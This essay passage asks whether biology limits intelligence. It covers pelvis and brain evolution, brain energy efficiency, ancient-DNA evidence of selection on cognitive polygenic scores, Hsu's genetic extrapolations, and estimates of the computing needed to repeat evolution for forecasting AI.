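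Biologists also disagree about what keeps the human pelvis narrow. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends a broader version of Washburn's idea that includes body temperature and the pelvic floor, the muscles that hold up the pelvic organs. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion from the Palomas and Dederiyeh pelves* reports that Neanderthal women's pelvises resembled those of modern women in the parts that matter for birth but differed in the parts that matter for walking. It concludes that the main conflict may have been between childbirth and the pelvic floor. Data from living women suggest that walking and the pelvic floor both matter. A large study of the UK Biobank, a medical database, linked wider birth canals to slower walking and more hip arthritis. Narrower birth canals were linked to fewer pelvic floor disorders but more obstructed labour, according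 to *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*.

Whatever keeps the pelvis narrow, its width limits the size of the head at birth, but most of the brain's growth comes afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, doubts that humans are right up against this limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he notes that some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. The birth canal could still have limited the adult brain indirectly, because moving more growth to after birth means a longer and more helpless childhood. The argument in *Plenty of Room Above Us* against a natural plateau would still hold if childhood or food supply had been the real limit, since a computer needs no childhood and can use far more energy than any animal.

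### Why the brain grew

Most explanations of hominin brain growth are ecological, social or cultural. On ecological explanations, larger brains helped hominins find and process food in difficult or changeable surroundings. If so, selection favoured practical problem-solving until the extra food no longer supplied the extra energy a larger brain used, which is the weak reading of premise 2.

According to social accounts, hominins needed larger brains to deal with each other. Competition between rivals can push an ability a long way, because each improvement by one makes the others' abilities less adequate. It might also have produced minds that are better at outwitting people than at physics or programming, which would leave machines more room to surpass people in those fields. Cultural accounts emphasise learning from others, which implies that much of what people can do comes from knowledge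 built up over generations. A machine with access to that knowledge would not have to rediscover it.

The evidence for these accounts is mostly correlational. For example, researchers check whether species with larger groups or richer diets have larger brains. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) objects that cause and effect could be reversed, since species that evolved large brains for some other reason might then have become able to live in large groups.

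González-Forero's 2024 paper tries to get around this with a simulation. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, the ovarian follicles that determine her fertility, and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and the skills bring in more energy. Genes control how she divides the energy at each age. Her chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant, and her fertility depends only on her follicles, so these are the only trait that selection acts on directly. The brain changes according to

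change in brain size = m × Σⱼ (Lⱼ × sⱼ)

where m is the supply of mutations and sⱼ is the strength of selection on follicles at age j. Lⱼ measures how far genetic changes that add follicles at that age also enlarge the brain, and Σⱼ means adding up the products for all ages. This is a long-term relative of the formula for a correlated response. If every L is zero, the brain does not change at all.

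The simulated brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms when individuals must get much of their food by solving problems alone and further learning keeps benefiting those who already know a lot. The second condition might hold when people can draw on accumulated culture. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model because individuals can rely on each other's skills. Competition sets off arms races, but these do not lead to stable human-sized brains and bodies because such brains use too much energy. With different settings, the model produces roughly the right adult brain and body sizes for seven hominin species.

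The researchers chose some of the settings to fit those sizes, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The simulated growth also differs from the fossils in places. For instance, simulated Neanderthal brains reach their final size much too early, and those of *Homo habilis* swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. In the model, survival is constant and only follicles affect fertility, so there is no direct selection on the brain. González-Forero says he has shown how the brain could have grown, but not that it did grow that way.

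The model supports the strong reading of premise 2, on which intelligence was a by-product, only in a narrow sense of "by-product". Skill brings in food, and food supports later fertility, so selection on follicles indirectly rewards skill. This is close to an ordinary ecological account. The more important result for the argument is that, at the end of the simulation, more skill would still increase fitness, but no change in how the genes divide the energy can raise fitness any further. In the model, the way the body develops stops skill from increasing, so a machine's advantage would come from not having such a body rather than from an objective aimed more directly at intelligence.

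### Brain growth as evidence of rising returns

Yudkowsky treats the growth of the brain as evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve. He argues that if a little more energy for the immune system would increase fitness by more than the same energy for the brain, selection should shift energy to the immune system until the two returns are equal. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would hardly help the animal, or more neurons would hardly improve its thinking, the brain should shrink and free the energy for other uses. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs had increased the fitness returns on additional brain tissue, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

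Yudkowsky also sees no sign that improvements got harder to find. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. His other reason comes from population genetics. A new mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population is only about twice its fitness advantage, so even a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only a 6 per cent chance. If each improvement had helped much less than the one before, chance would have eliminated nearly all of them and the brain would have stopped growing. He concludes that there is no reason to expect the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level, for evolution or for engineers.

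The fossil evidence for this is mixed. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Before each period, brain size had changed little for most of a million years or longer. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most growth happened within species and was faster in more recent lineages, which is closer to what Yudkowsky describes. The long pauses suggest that the benefit of a larger brain depended on circumstances as well as on how good the brain already was.

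Brains can also grow when each additional gram helps less than the last. If food becomes easier to get, an animal can support a larger brain despite these diminishing returns. Growth alone therefore doesn't show that returns rose. In González-Forero's simulation, learning always has diminishing returns, but the brain still doubles in size as long as they diminish slowly.

Yudkowsky distinguishes gains in fitness from gains in cognitive ability. The mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme ability, had only one child. If hominins preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny cognitive advantage might have produced many more children, and each improvement would then look more useful for solving problems in the fossil record than it was. Selection on the brain may also have intensified over time and hidden a rise in the difficulty of improving it, although Yudkowsky thinks there is little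 room for this.

Some of the gains may also be unrepeatable. One reason humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not is that billions of humans share knowledge through speech and writing. Acquiring language may have helped enormously once, but a still better brain might not bring another gain of that size. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed every such threshold already. This judgement about what lies ahead is plausible, but fossils cannot confirm it. He also accepts that the returns on larger brains may have levelled off recently. His argument is strongest against the claim that small gains in intelligence always need enormous increases in brain size, since going from a chimpanzee-sized brain to a human one took only a fourfold increase.

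### The case that the brain is near an optimum

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED magazine, takes the opposite view and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and that nobody has shown that its limit is far above us.

A finite limit to intelligence could be almost anywhere, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were exactly where food supply and childhood stopped one primate's brain from growing. These constraints also explain why evolution might not have made a possible improvement, which answers the evolutionary optimality challenge. People also differ greatly in ability, so even if someone is at the maximum, most people are not. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much in science as an average person, though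 his brain was not twice the size.

Kelly is more persuasive when he says that intelligence is not one quantity. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't do. He argues that no mind can be the best at everything, because every design involves tradeoffs. This claim is related to the no-free-lunch theorems about search methods. But a tradeoff limits what a design can do with a fixed amount of resources. Someone with a larger budget can build a separate specialist for each job and a system that chooses between them. Even if Kelly is right that no single machine will do everything better than people, it doesn't follow that people are at the maximum.

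Some biological evidence suggests that brain circuits are near an optimum. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have brains that look very different but share the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation. When distant lineages evolve the same solution, there may be little left to improve. However, all these animals build their circuits from neurons, so the similarity is evidence about the best way to arrange neurons and offers little evidence about silicon.

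Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in his essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain gets nearly as much computation out of each joule as any practical machine of its kind could. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each passes on one signal a second and the whole brain uses 20 watts, each signal takes about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is nearly 70 million times Landauer's minimum, which seems to leave enormous room for improvement.

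Cannell argues that most of this room for improvement does not exist. A signal at a synapse does something like multiplying by a stored number, which takes many elementary operations. Each operation needs much more than the minimum energy to be reliable despite thermal noise. He also calculated that moving information along wires uses a large part of the energy in both brains and chips.

Critics on the forum objected most strongly to the calculation about wires. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiny cells that pass a bit along, each using a fixed amount of energy. Coaxial cables and optical fibres carry signals over long distances with much less energy than this model implies, so his figure describes certain kinds of wiring and is not a law of physics. A circuit can also, in principle, recover some of the energy that makes a bit reliable, so not all of it has to turn into heat. Reversible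 computers, which avoid erasing information, could use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they are far from practical use.

A brain that is efficient at passing signals may still be inefficient at a given task. If someone takes 20 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head, their brain uses about 400 joules in that time, whereas a computer chip can do it with less than a millionth of a joule. Arithmetic is an extreme case, because the brain evolved for other things. But it shows that the number of operations a method needs can matter far more than the energy per operation. Nobody knows how few operations general intelligence needs.

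Cannell has also argued that more neurons would not have helped much. Whales and elephants have plenty of room for larger brains, yet their numbers of neurons and synapses levelled off at roughly the human scale. But their neurons are larger and further apart than ours, so signal delay may have limited their brains before extra neurons stopped being useful. He adds that the human brain is already too large for one lifetime's experience, based on a rule for how much training data a language model of a given size should have. How to convert neurons and experience into model size and training data is very uncertain. Even if the conversion were right, the rule would imply that more data would help more than more neurons, not that more neurons would be useless.

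Cannell concluded that if the brain is already efficient, chips will have little room left to improve by the time they match it, so further progress will be slower. He did not conclude that machines could never surpass people.

### One brain and one data centre

The largest AI data centres running in 2026 use roughly a gigawatt. Suppose one is a kilometre across and optical fibre connects its far ends.

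| | Human brain | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 1,000,000,000 watts |
| Width | 15 centimetres | 1 kilometre |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | about 200,000,000 metres per second |
| Time for a signal to cross | 2 milliseconds | 5 microseconds |

The data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. It is more than 6,000 times as wide as a brain, yet a signal crosses it in 1/400 of the time. Switches and chips add delays that the table leaves out, but most nerve fibres in the brain are also much slower than 75 metres per second. Counting only transmission time, a signal could cross a machine 400 kilometres wide in the time the fastest nerve signals take to cross a brain.

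Suppose Cannell is right about the brain, and a machine needs 10,000 times as much power to do the same thinking. The machine would use 200 kilowatts, costing $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre could still do as much thinking as 5,000 people.

More thinking does not automatically mean greater ability. Yudkowsky mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team that anyone in the world could join. Yudkowsky thinks that people combine their efforts especially badly and that machines could do better. How much better depends on the methods engineers find, which we cannot predict from the number of watts or the efficiency of each watt. If machines stay inefficient, replacing people with them will be expensive and may not be worthwhile for many jobs. But someone could still build one very capable system and use it for problems that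 justify the expense.

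## Ten thousand years of selection in ancient human DNA

Ancient skulls show how large brains were, but not how well people could reason. Using DNA from human remains, geneticists can check whether the variants linked to mental ability today became more or less common over time. If natural selection had not acted on intelligence, the frequencies of those variants should have drifted with no consistent trend.

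Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, looked for such trends in the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and neighbouring parts of the Middle East over the past 18,000 years. The data were new for 10,016 of them. The team also included data from 6,438 living people.

### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants affect a trait such as height or performance on an intelligence test, and nearly all of them have tiny effects. To find them, geneticists compare the DNA of very many living people and estimate how much higher or lower the trait tends to be in people who carry each variant. This is called a genome-wide association study. A polygenic score adds up the estimates for one person:

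score = w₁ × G₁ + w₂ × G₂ + w₃ × G₃ + …

G is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and w is the variant's estimated effect. Suppose three variants have effects of 0.03, 0.02 and −0.04. Someone with two copies of the first and one copy of each of the other two scores 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.04. Real scores use hundreds or thousands of variants.

These scores predict behaviour only weakly. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) built a score for schooling that explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in Icelanders' years of education. People who scored one standard deviation higher averaged 3.8 more IQ points, about a quarter of a standard deviation of IQ. A shift of one standard deviation in a population's average score therefore corresponds to a much smaller shift in anything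 the score predicts.

### Separating selection from migration and chance

A variant can become more common without helping anyone have children. Early farmers and later steppe herders spread across Europe during this period, and variants common among the newcomers became more common wherever they settled. Frequencies also change by chance, which geneticists call genetic drift.

Akbari and colleagues used the rest of the genome to estimate how much change to expect from these causes. They measured how similar each person's DNA was to everyone else's, since people with similar ancestry should have similar scores whenever they lived. Then they asked whether knowing a person's date improved the prediction:

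scoreᵢ = a + γ × tᵢ + gᵢ + eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the date when person i lived, in units of ten thousand years, gᵢ is the part of the score associated with ancestry, eᵢ is the remaining individual variation and a is a constant. The main quantity is γ, the change over ten thousand years that ancestry does not account for, in standard deviations of the score among living people. The team also built dummy scores from the same variants, with the direction of each effect chosen at random. These should show no real trend, so the team used any trend that did appear to decide how far to discount the results for the real scores.

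Correcting for ancestry made a large difference for height. A simple regression gave overwhelming evidence that the height score had changed over time (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹), but the trend was not significant after the correction (p = 0.21).

Directional selection, which pushes a variant's frequency consistently up or down, explained only about 2 per cent of the changes in frequency. The team still found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of such selection above 99 per cent. Variants that affect behaviour were not noticeably over-represented among them, probably because each has too small an effect to stand out. A polygenic score can reveal a trend that thousands of such variants share.

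### The rise in the scores

| Score | Change over 10,000 years, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 | 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | 0.13 |
| Household income | +1.12 | 0.12 |

For intelligence tests, the standard error implies a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.0, which covers sampling error but not any bias in the method. Most of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. The change was also spread very thinly over the genome. The team had to drop between 449 and 1,056 places from the three scores before the signals disappeared.

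Ten thousand years is about 345 generations of 29 years, so the genetic score for intelligence rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. The breeder in the earlier example, who chose the best quarter of animals on a problem-solving test, gained 0.64 standard deviations per generation, about 300 times as much. The comparison is loose because the first figure describes a genetic score and the second describes the trait itself, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

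Akbari and colleagues also estimated a correlation of 0.13 between how strongly selection favoured each variant and how much the variant raises intelligence-test performance today. This correlation plays much the same role as the genetic correlation in the formula for a correlated response, and it is close to the 0.1 in the example of a breeder who selects on a loosely related trait.

A score for brain volume showed no significant trend. The rise in the intelligence score therefore probably didn't come from larger brains, though a weak score could miss a small change.

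### Which trait did selection favour?

The weights in these scores come from data on people in modern industrial societies. Stone Age farmers had no household incomes or intelligence test scores, and a variant that now helps a child stay in school may have had a quite different effect on them. For this reason, the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter.

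The three scores also overlap, so the rises in the table are not three independent findings. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* reports a genetic correlation above 0.70 between cognitive ability and schooling. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of the schooling score. Both parts had risen, and the difference between them was not significant.

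Health is another possible target of selection. Scores for body fat and waist size fell over the same period, largely because of variants that also raise the scores for intelligence, schooling and income. These data cannot rule out the possibility that selection favoured people who stored less fat, and that the intelligence score rose only as a side effect.

*Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) lists hidden differences in ancestry between the groups in a sample as a main source of error in this kind of research. If the correction for ancestry was incomplete, migration could have caused some of the apparent selection. Akbari and colleagues checked this for schooling by using effects estimated in East Asian people, whose pattern of ancestry is unrelated to the European one. The signal remained (p = 0.00007). They also used effects estimated within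 families, which differences in ancestry cannot bias. This check relied on far fewer people and gave a weaker result (p = 0.027). Bias from ancestry is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend in schooling. The same is probably true of the intelligence score, because it overlaps so much with the schooling score.

The study tracked change over time in only one region, and scores built from European data are less accurate in other populations, so its results do not support any ranking of populations. David Reich, its senior author, expects future work to find that similar pressures acted on some of the same traits in many parts of the world.

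### Selection in the opposite direction

Genetic variants linked to more schooling were becoming rarer in twentieth-century Iceland. Kong and colleagues combined DNA with a nearly complete national genealogy to study the families of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. Women who were one standard deviation higher on a genetic score based on these variants had 0.084 fewer children on average, and those who became mothers had their first child about seven months later. The pattern in men was similar but weaker.

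Timing seems to explain most of this. Mothers aged 21 or younger had 18 per cent of the children, and without these births, the relation between a woman's score and her number of children disappears. Women with high scores had fewer children in their twenties but made up for it after 30, though not enough to match the children that other women had before 22. Staying in school longer was only part of the reason, because among women with the same amount of education, those with higher scores still had fewer children. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score also reflects a tendency to plan ahead.

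They estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The score misses most of the genetic influence on schooling. If the missing part behaves the same way, the full genetic component fell by about 0.028 standard deviations per decade. These declines correspond to 0.038 and 0.30 IQ points per decade, respectively. Over much of the twentieth century, however, IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade. Most researchers attribute this rise, called the Flynn effect, to better schooling and living conditions. The environment therefore changed test performance about ten times as much as the larger genetic estimate, and in the opposite direction.

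At Iceland's rate of decline, 0.010 per decade, the schooling score would lose its whole ten-thousand-year rise in about 630 years. This comparison is rough because the two teams built their scores differently. It also compares eighty years in one country with an average over hundreds of generations, during which rises and declines may have partly cancelled out.

Britain shows a similar pattern. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) used the UK Biobank to compare 33 polygenic scores with people's numbers of children. From these they calculated how far each average score should shift in one generation because some people have larger families than others. The average score for schooling should fall by 0.030 standard deviations per generation, and the score for cognitive ability by 0.014.

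They explain this with an economic theory of fertility. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but a parent who takes time off to raise them also gives up more income. If the second effect outweighs the first for people with low incomes, and the two roughly balance for people with high incomes, selection against these variants should be concentrated among poorer people. The British data showed this pattern. Selection was also stronger among people who lived without a partner, for whom childcare takes up more time, and it reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later.

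Evidence from other populations supports the explanation less well. In a study of three generations of Americans, Hugh-Jones (2024) found selection in the same direction, and it was again stronger among poorer and unmarried parents. The theory predicts that it should also be stronger among younger and less educated parents, but it was not. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* also cites population registers from several countries in which education and number of children are correlated in opposite directions for men and women.

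These mechanisms would all have worked differently before schools, wages and contraception. The ancient DNA and the modern data together suggest that the relation between these variants and fitness was weakly positive for several thousand years, then close to zero, and recently negative.

### How far could human variation go?

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who helped found a laboratory for the genetics of cognition, argues that the genetic variants people already carry would be enough to produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he put the possible improvement at very roughly 100 standard deviations, or an IQ of over 1,000. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) gives the calculation.

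Suppose that at each of N places in the genome some people carry a variant that lowers ability slightly, that all these variants have equal effects, and that the effects simply add up. If each variant has frequency p, and we count one copy per place for simplicity, the average person carries N × p of them. The standard deviation of that number is √(N × p × (1 − p)). Someone who carried none would therefore be above average by

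N × p ÷ √(N × p × (1 − p)) standard deviations.

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.5, this is 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100, which is Hsu's figure. But Hsu also reports that the harmful variants seem to be mostly rare, and his worked example uses p = 0.1. The average person then carries 1,000 of them and the standard deviation is 30, so the gain is about 33 standard deviations. The formula also leaves out the environment. If genes account for only half of the variation in ability, each result must be divided by √2.

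| Frequency of the harmful variants | Gain if genes explain all variation | Gain if genes explain half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 24 |

Unequal effects would lower all four numbers. The value of 10,000 for N is also uncertain, because Hsu estimated it from a few thousand people and the noise in the data was larger than the signal. Still, he estimates that von Neumann was about 6 standard deviations above average, so even a gain of 24 would be far outside human experience.

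Plant and animal breeding give the idea some support. Hsu quotes the population geneticist James Crow on the Illinois maize lines, which breeders began selecting for oil and protein content near the end of the nineteenth century. After more than 100 generations of selection in opposite directions, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by some 32 times the original standard deviation, and oil content in the high-oil strain was still rising. The high-oil strain accounts for only part of that difference, but it still ended up far beyond any plant in the original field. Similarly, domestic hens lay almost an egg a day, whereas wild chickens lay about one a month.

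These breeders worked in small steps. They measured real plants or birds in every generation, and any too unhealthy to reproduce dropped out. New mutations had a century to accumulate in the maize. Hsu's ideal person would instead combine thousands of variants that have never occurred together, each chosen for its effect in ordinary people.

The main question is whether those effects would still add up. Hsu defends additivity by pointing out that two rare variants seldom occur in the same person, so differences between people look additive even if the genes interact strongly. This is a good reason to trust the scores within the normal range, but it also means that we can learn little from ordinary people's data about what happens outside it.

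Height shows the problem clearly, because Hsu obtained about the same number of variants for it as for intelligence. Adult height has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres within each sex, so a gain of 100 standard deviations would make a person about 7 metres taller, and even 33 would add more than 2 metres. Bones and circulation would fail long before a person had all the variants that increase height. Intelligence has no such obvious limit, but brains also need blood, energy and time to grow, and nobody knows where further gains would stop.

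Side effects are harder to judge. The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer young, and a genome rebuilt for intelligence alone could cause worse problems. But if most of the harmful variants are recent mutations that selection has not yet removed, a person without them might be healthier as well as more intelligent. That would also meet the evolutionary optimality challenge, since new mutations appear faster than selection can remove them all. The overlap with diabetes risk in the ancient data fits this possibility, but it involves small shifts in common variation and cannot show that thousands of simultaneous changes would be safe.

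Hsu's argument makes it likely that people could be more able than anyone so far, but it does not support 100 standard deviations or any other specific figure. Unused variation on this scale would be surprising if selection had consistently favoured intelligence above everything else. The strong claim, that selection did not favour intelligence, is wrong because variants linked to intelligence became more common over thousands of years by more than migration and chance can explain, even if better thinking was only part of the reason. The weak claim holds because selection favoured these variants only loosely and acted against them when living conditions changed.

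## Estimates of the computing needed to repeat evolution

Natural selection was poorly targeted at intelligence, but it acted on enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Several researchers have tried to measure this advantage by estimating how much computing it would take to simulate the whole process.

The estimates are in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The number of FLOP measures the total work in a computation, while FLOPS, with a final S, means operations per second and measures a computer's speed. A year has about 30 million seconds, so mistaking a speed for a year's total gives an error of a factor of about 30 million.

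### Simulating every brain since the first nervous systems

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. Testing how well each candidate performs usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution. For animals, this means simulating their brains, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many neurons are alive at any time. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is a high estimate, because most small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans add little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

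The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation must be. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOPS, and a model that also divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Nobody knows whether intelligence depends on any of this detail. If it doesn't, a model that treats groups of neurons as units might take 100 to 1,000 times less computing power than the very simple model.

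The required speed is the number of neurons, times the cost of each, times a billion because each year of computing has to cover a billion years of evolution. For the simple model this gives

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOPS.

The most detailed neuron models need about 10¹⁰ FLOPS per neuron, which raises the result to 10⁴⁴. The simplest need about 1 FLOPS per neuron, which lowers it to 10³⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their upper figure follows from their inputs, but their lower one is 1,000 times too small and would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes.

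The correction helps their conclusion that even a century of growth in computing power would not close the gap. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century allows 15 tenfold increases, which would bring the fastest supercomputer to about 10³¹ FLOPS. That is just about enough if repeating evolution takes 10³¹ FLOPS, but 1,000 times too slow if it takes 10³⁴.

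### Evolution's total and the largest training runs

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated a total instead of a speed. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world economy profoundly, and Cotra wanted to forecast when it might arrive. She used several biological reference points, or anchors, for the computing that its training might take. Evolution was the most demanding of them:

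10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first number is the time since the earliest nervous systems, about 600 million years, rounded down. The second comes mostly from nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons each. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and that each one's nervous system performed about 10,000 operations per second.

To compare the estimates with each other and with real training runs, we need to convert them to the same units.

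| | Total FLOP | Speed needed to finish in one year, in FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons (corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 10³⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴⁴ |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³³ |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row is the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Larger training runs may exist, since companies often keep these figures secret. Cotra's total for evolution is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It would have to keep growing at that rate for another 20 years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is very unlikely because electricity and money would run out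 first. Epoch AI describes a data centre in New Carlisle with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the whole site would need more than four trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra did not expect engineers to need this much computing. She considered it very likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the efficiency of training algorithms has since roughly tripled each year, whereas she had assumed an annual gain of about 30 per cent. It also notes that AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. Engineers achieved this with a tiny fraction of the computing estimated for evolution, so that estimate is better read as an upper limit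 than as a forecast.

Even as an upper limit, the estimate could be too low, because it covers only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, doubts that simulating every neuron in history would be enough to simulate evolution, since an animal also needs a body and surroundings in which it can succeed or fail. Shulman and Bostrom agree that simulating a world down to its molecules would take far too much computing. They also considered evolving robots in the real world, but that could take millions of years. But they doubt that an exact copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence, and AI programs already learn in very simple artificial worlds. Cotra could have lowered her estimate because engineers can use smaller populations and clearer measures of success than nature does. She didn't, partly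 to allow for computing she might have missed, such as that needed to simulate the DNA of early animals.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find a firmer limit from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted this energy into FLOP at the rate a human brain or body achieves, and got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. But a direct calculation gives about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, a million times more than their higher limit. This calculation uses the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth, a period of 10¹⁶ seconds, and a 20-watt brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as an unpolished draft, and it isn't a good reason to lower Cotra's figure.

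### How much would selecting for intelligence save?

Shulman and Bostrom expected savings from skipping cell biology and selecting only for intelligence. They also thought that a test of intelligence might need much less computing than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. They found no way to estimate the combined savings, which they said could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

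A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 2 billion times the largest known training run. A saving of 10 would reduce it to 10³¹, or 20,000 times that run, and a saving of 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which a laptop could finish in a few hours.

The biological evidence gives a rough idea of how much of this could come from aim. The breeder's selection in the earlier example was perhaps 3,000 times as strong as natural selection on human brain weight. If artificial evolution therefore needed 3,000 times fewer generations, it would still take about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, some 70 billion times the largest known run. Even this assumption is generous, because a breeder makes fast progress by using existing variation, and because part of the factor of 3,000 comes from strict selection rather than good aim.

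A better objective would therefore probably provide only a small part of the reduction in computing that engineers would need. Most of the reduction would have to come from smaller populations, shorter tests and better search methods.

Engineers could also reduce the computing needed by starting from a later point in evolution. Suppose that the population had been a constant ten million people over the seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, and that each person's brain performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. Their brains would have performed about 2 × 10³⁶ operations, or one part in 50,000 of Cotra's total. The true figure is lower because real hominins were fewer and mostly had smaller brains. However, engineers could skip the earlier stages only if they already had a machine with the abilities of an ape, and 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP is still 4 billion times the largest known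 training run.

### Would evolution succeed a second time?

All these estimates assume that if someone repeated evolution on one planet, human-level intelligence would appear again. We can't infer this just from the fact that it appeared here, because however rarely evolution produces intelligent observers, all of them will find that it did so on their own planet. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence suggests that it isn't.

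Two rules for reasoning about such effects give conflicting answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories on which many observers like you exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between self-sampling and self-indication with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling, a room number that low was certain after heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. With self-indication, you should have thought tails 100 times as likely as heads before you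 saw your room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so the probability of heads is one half.

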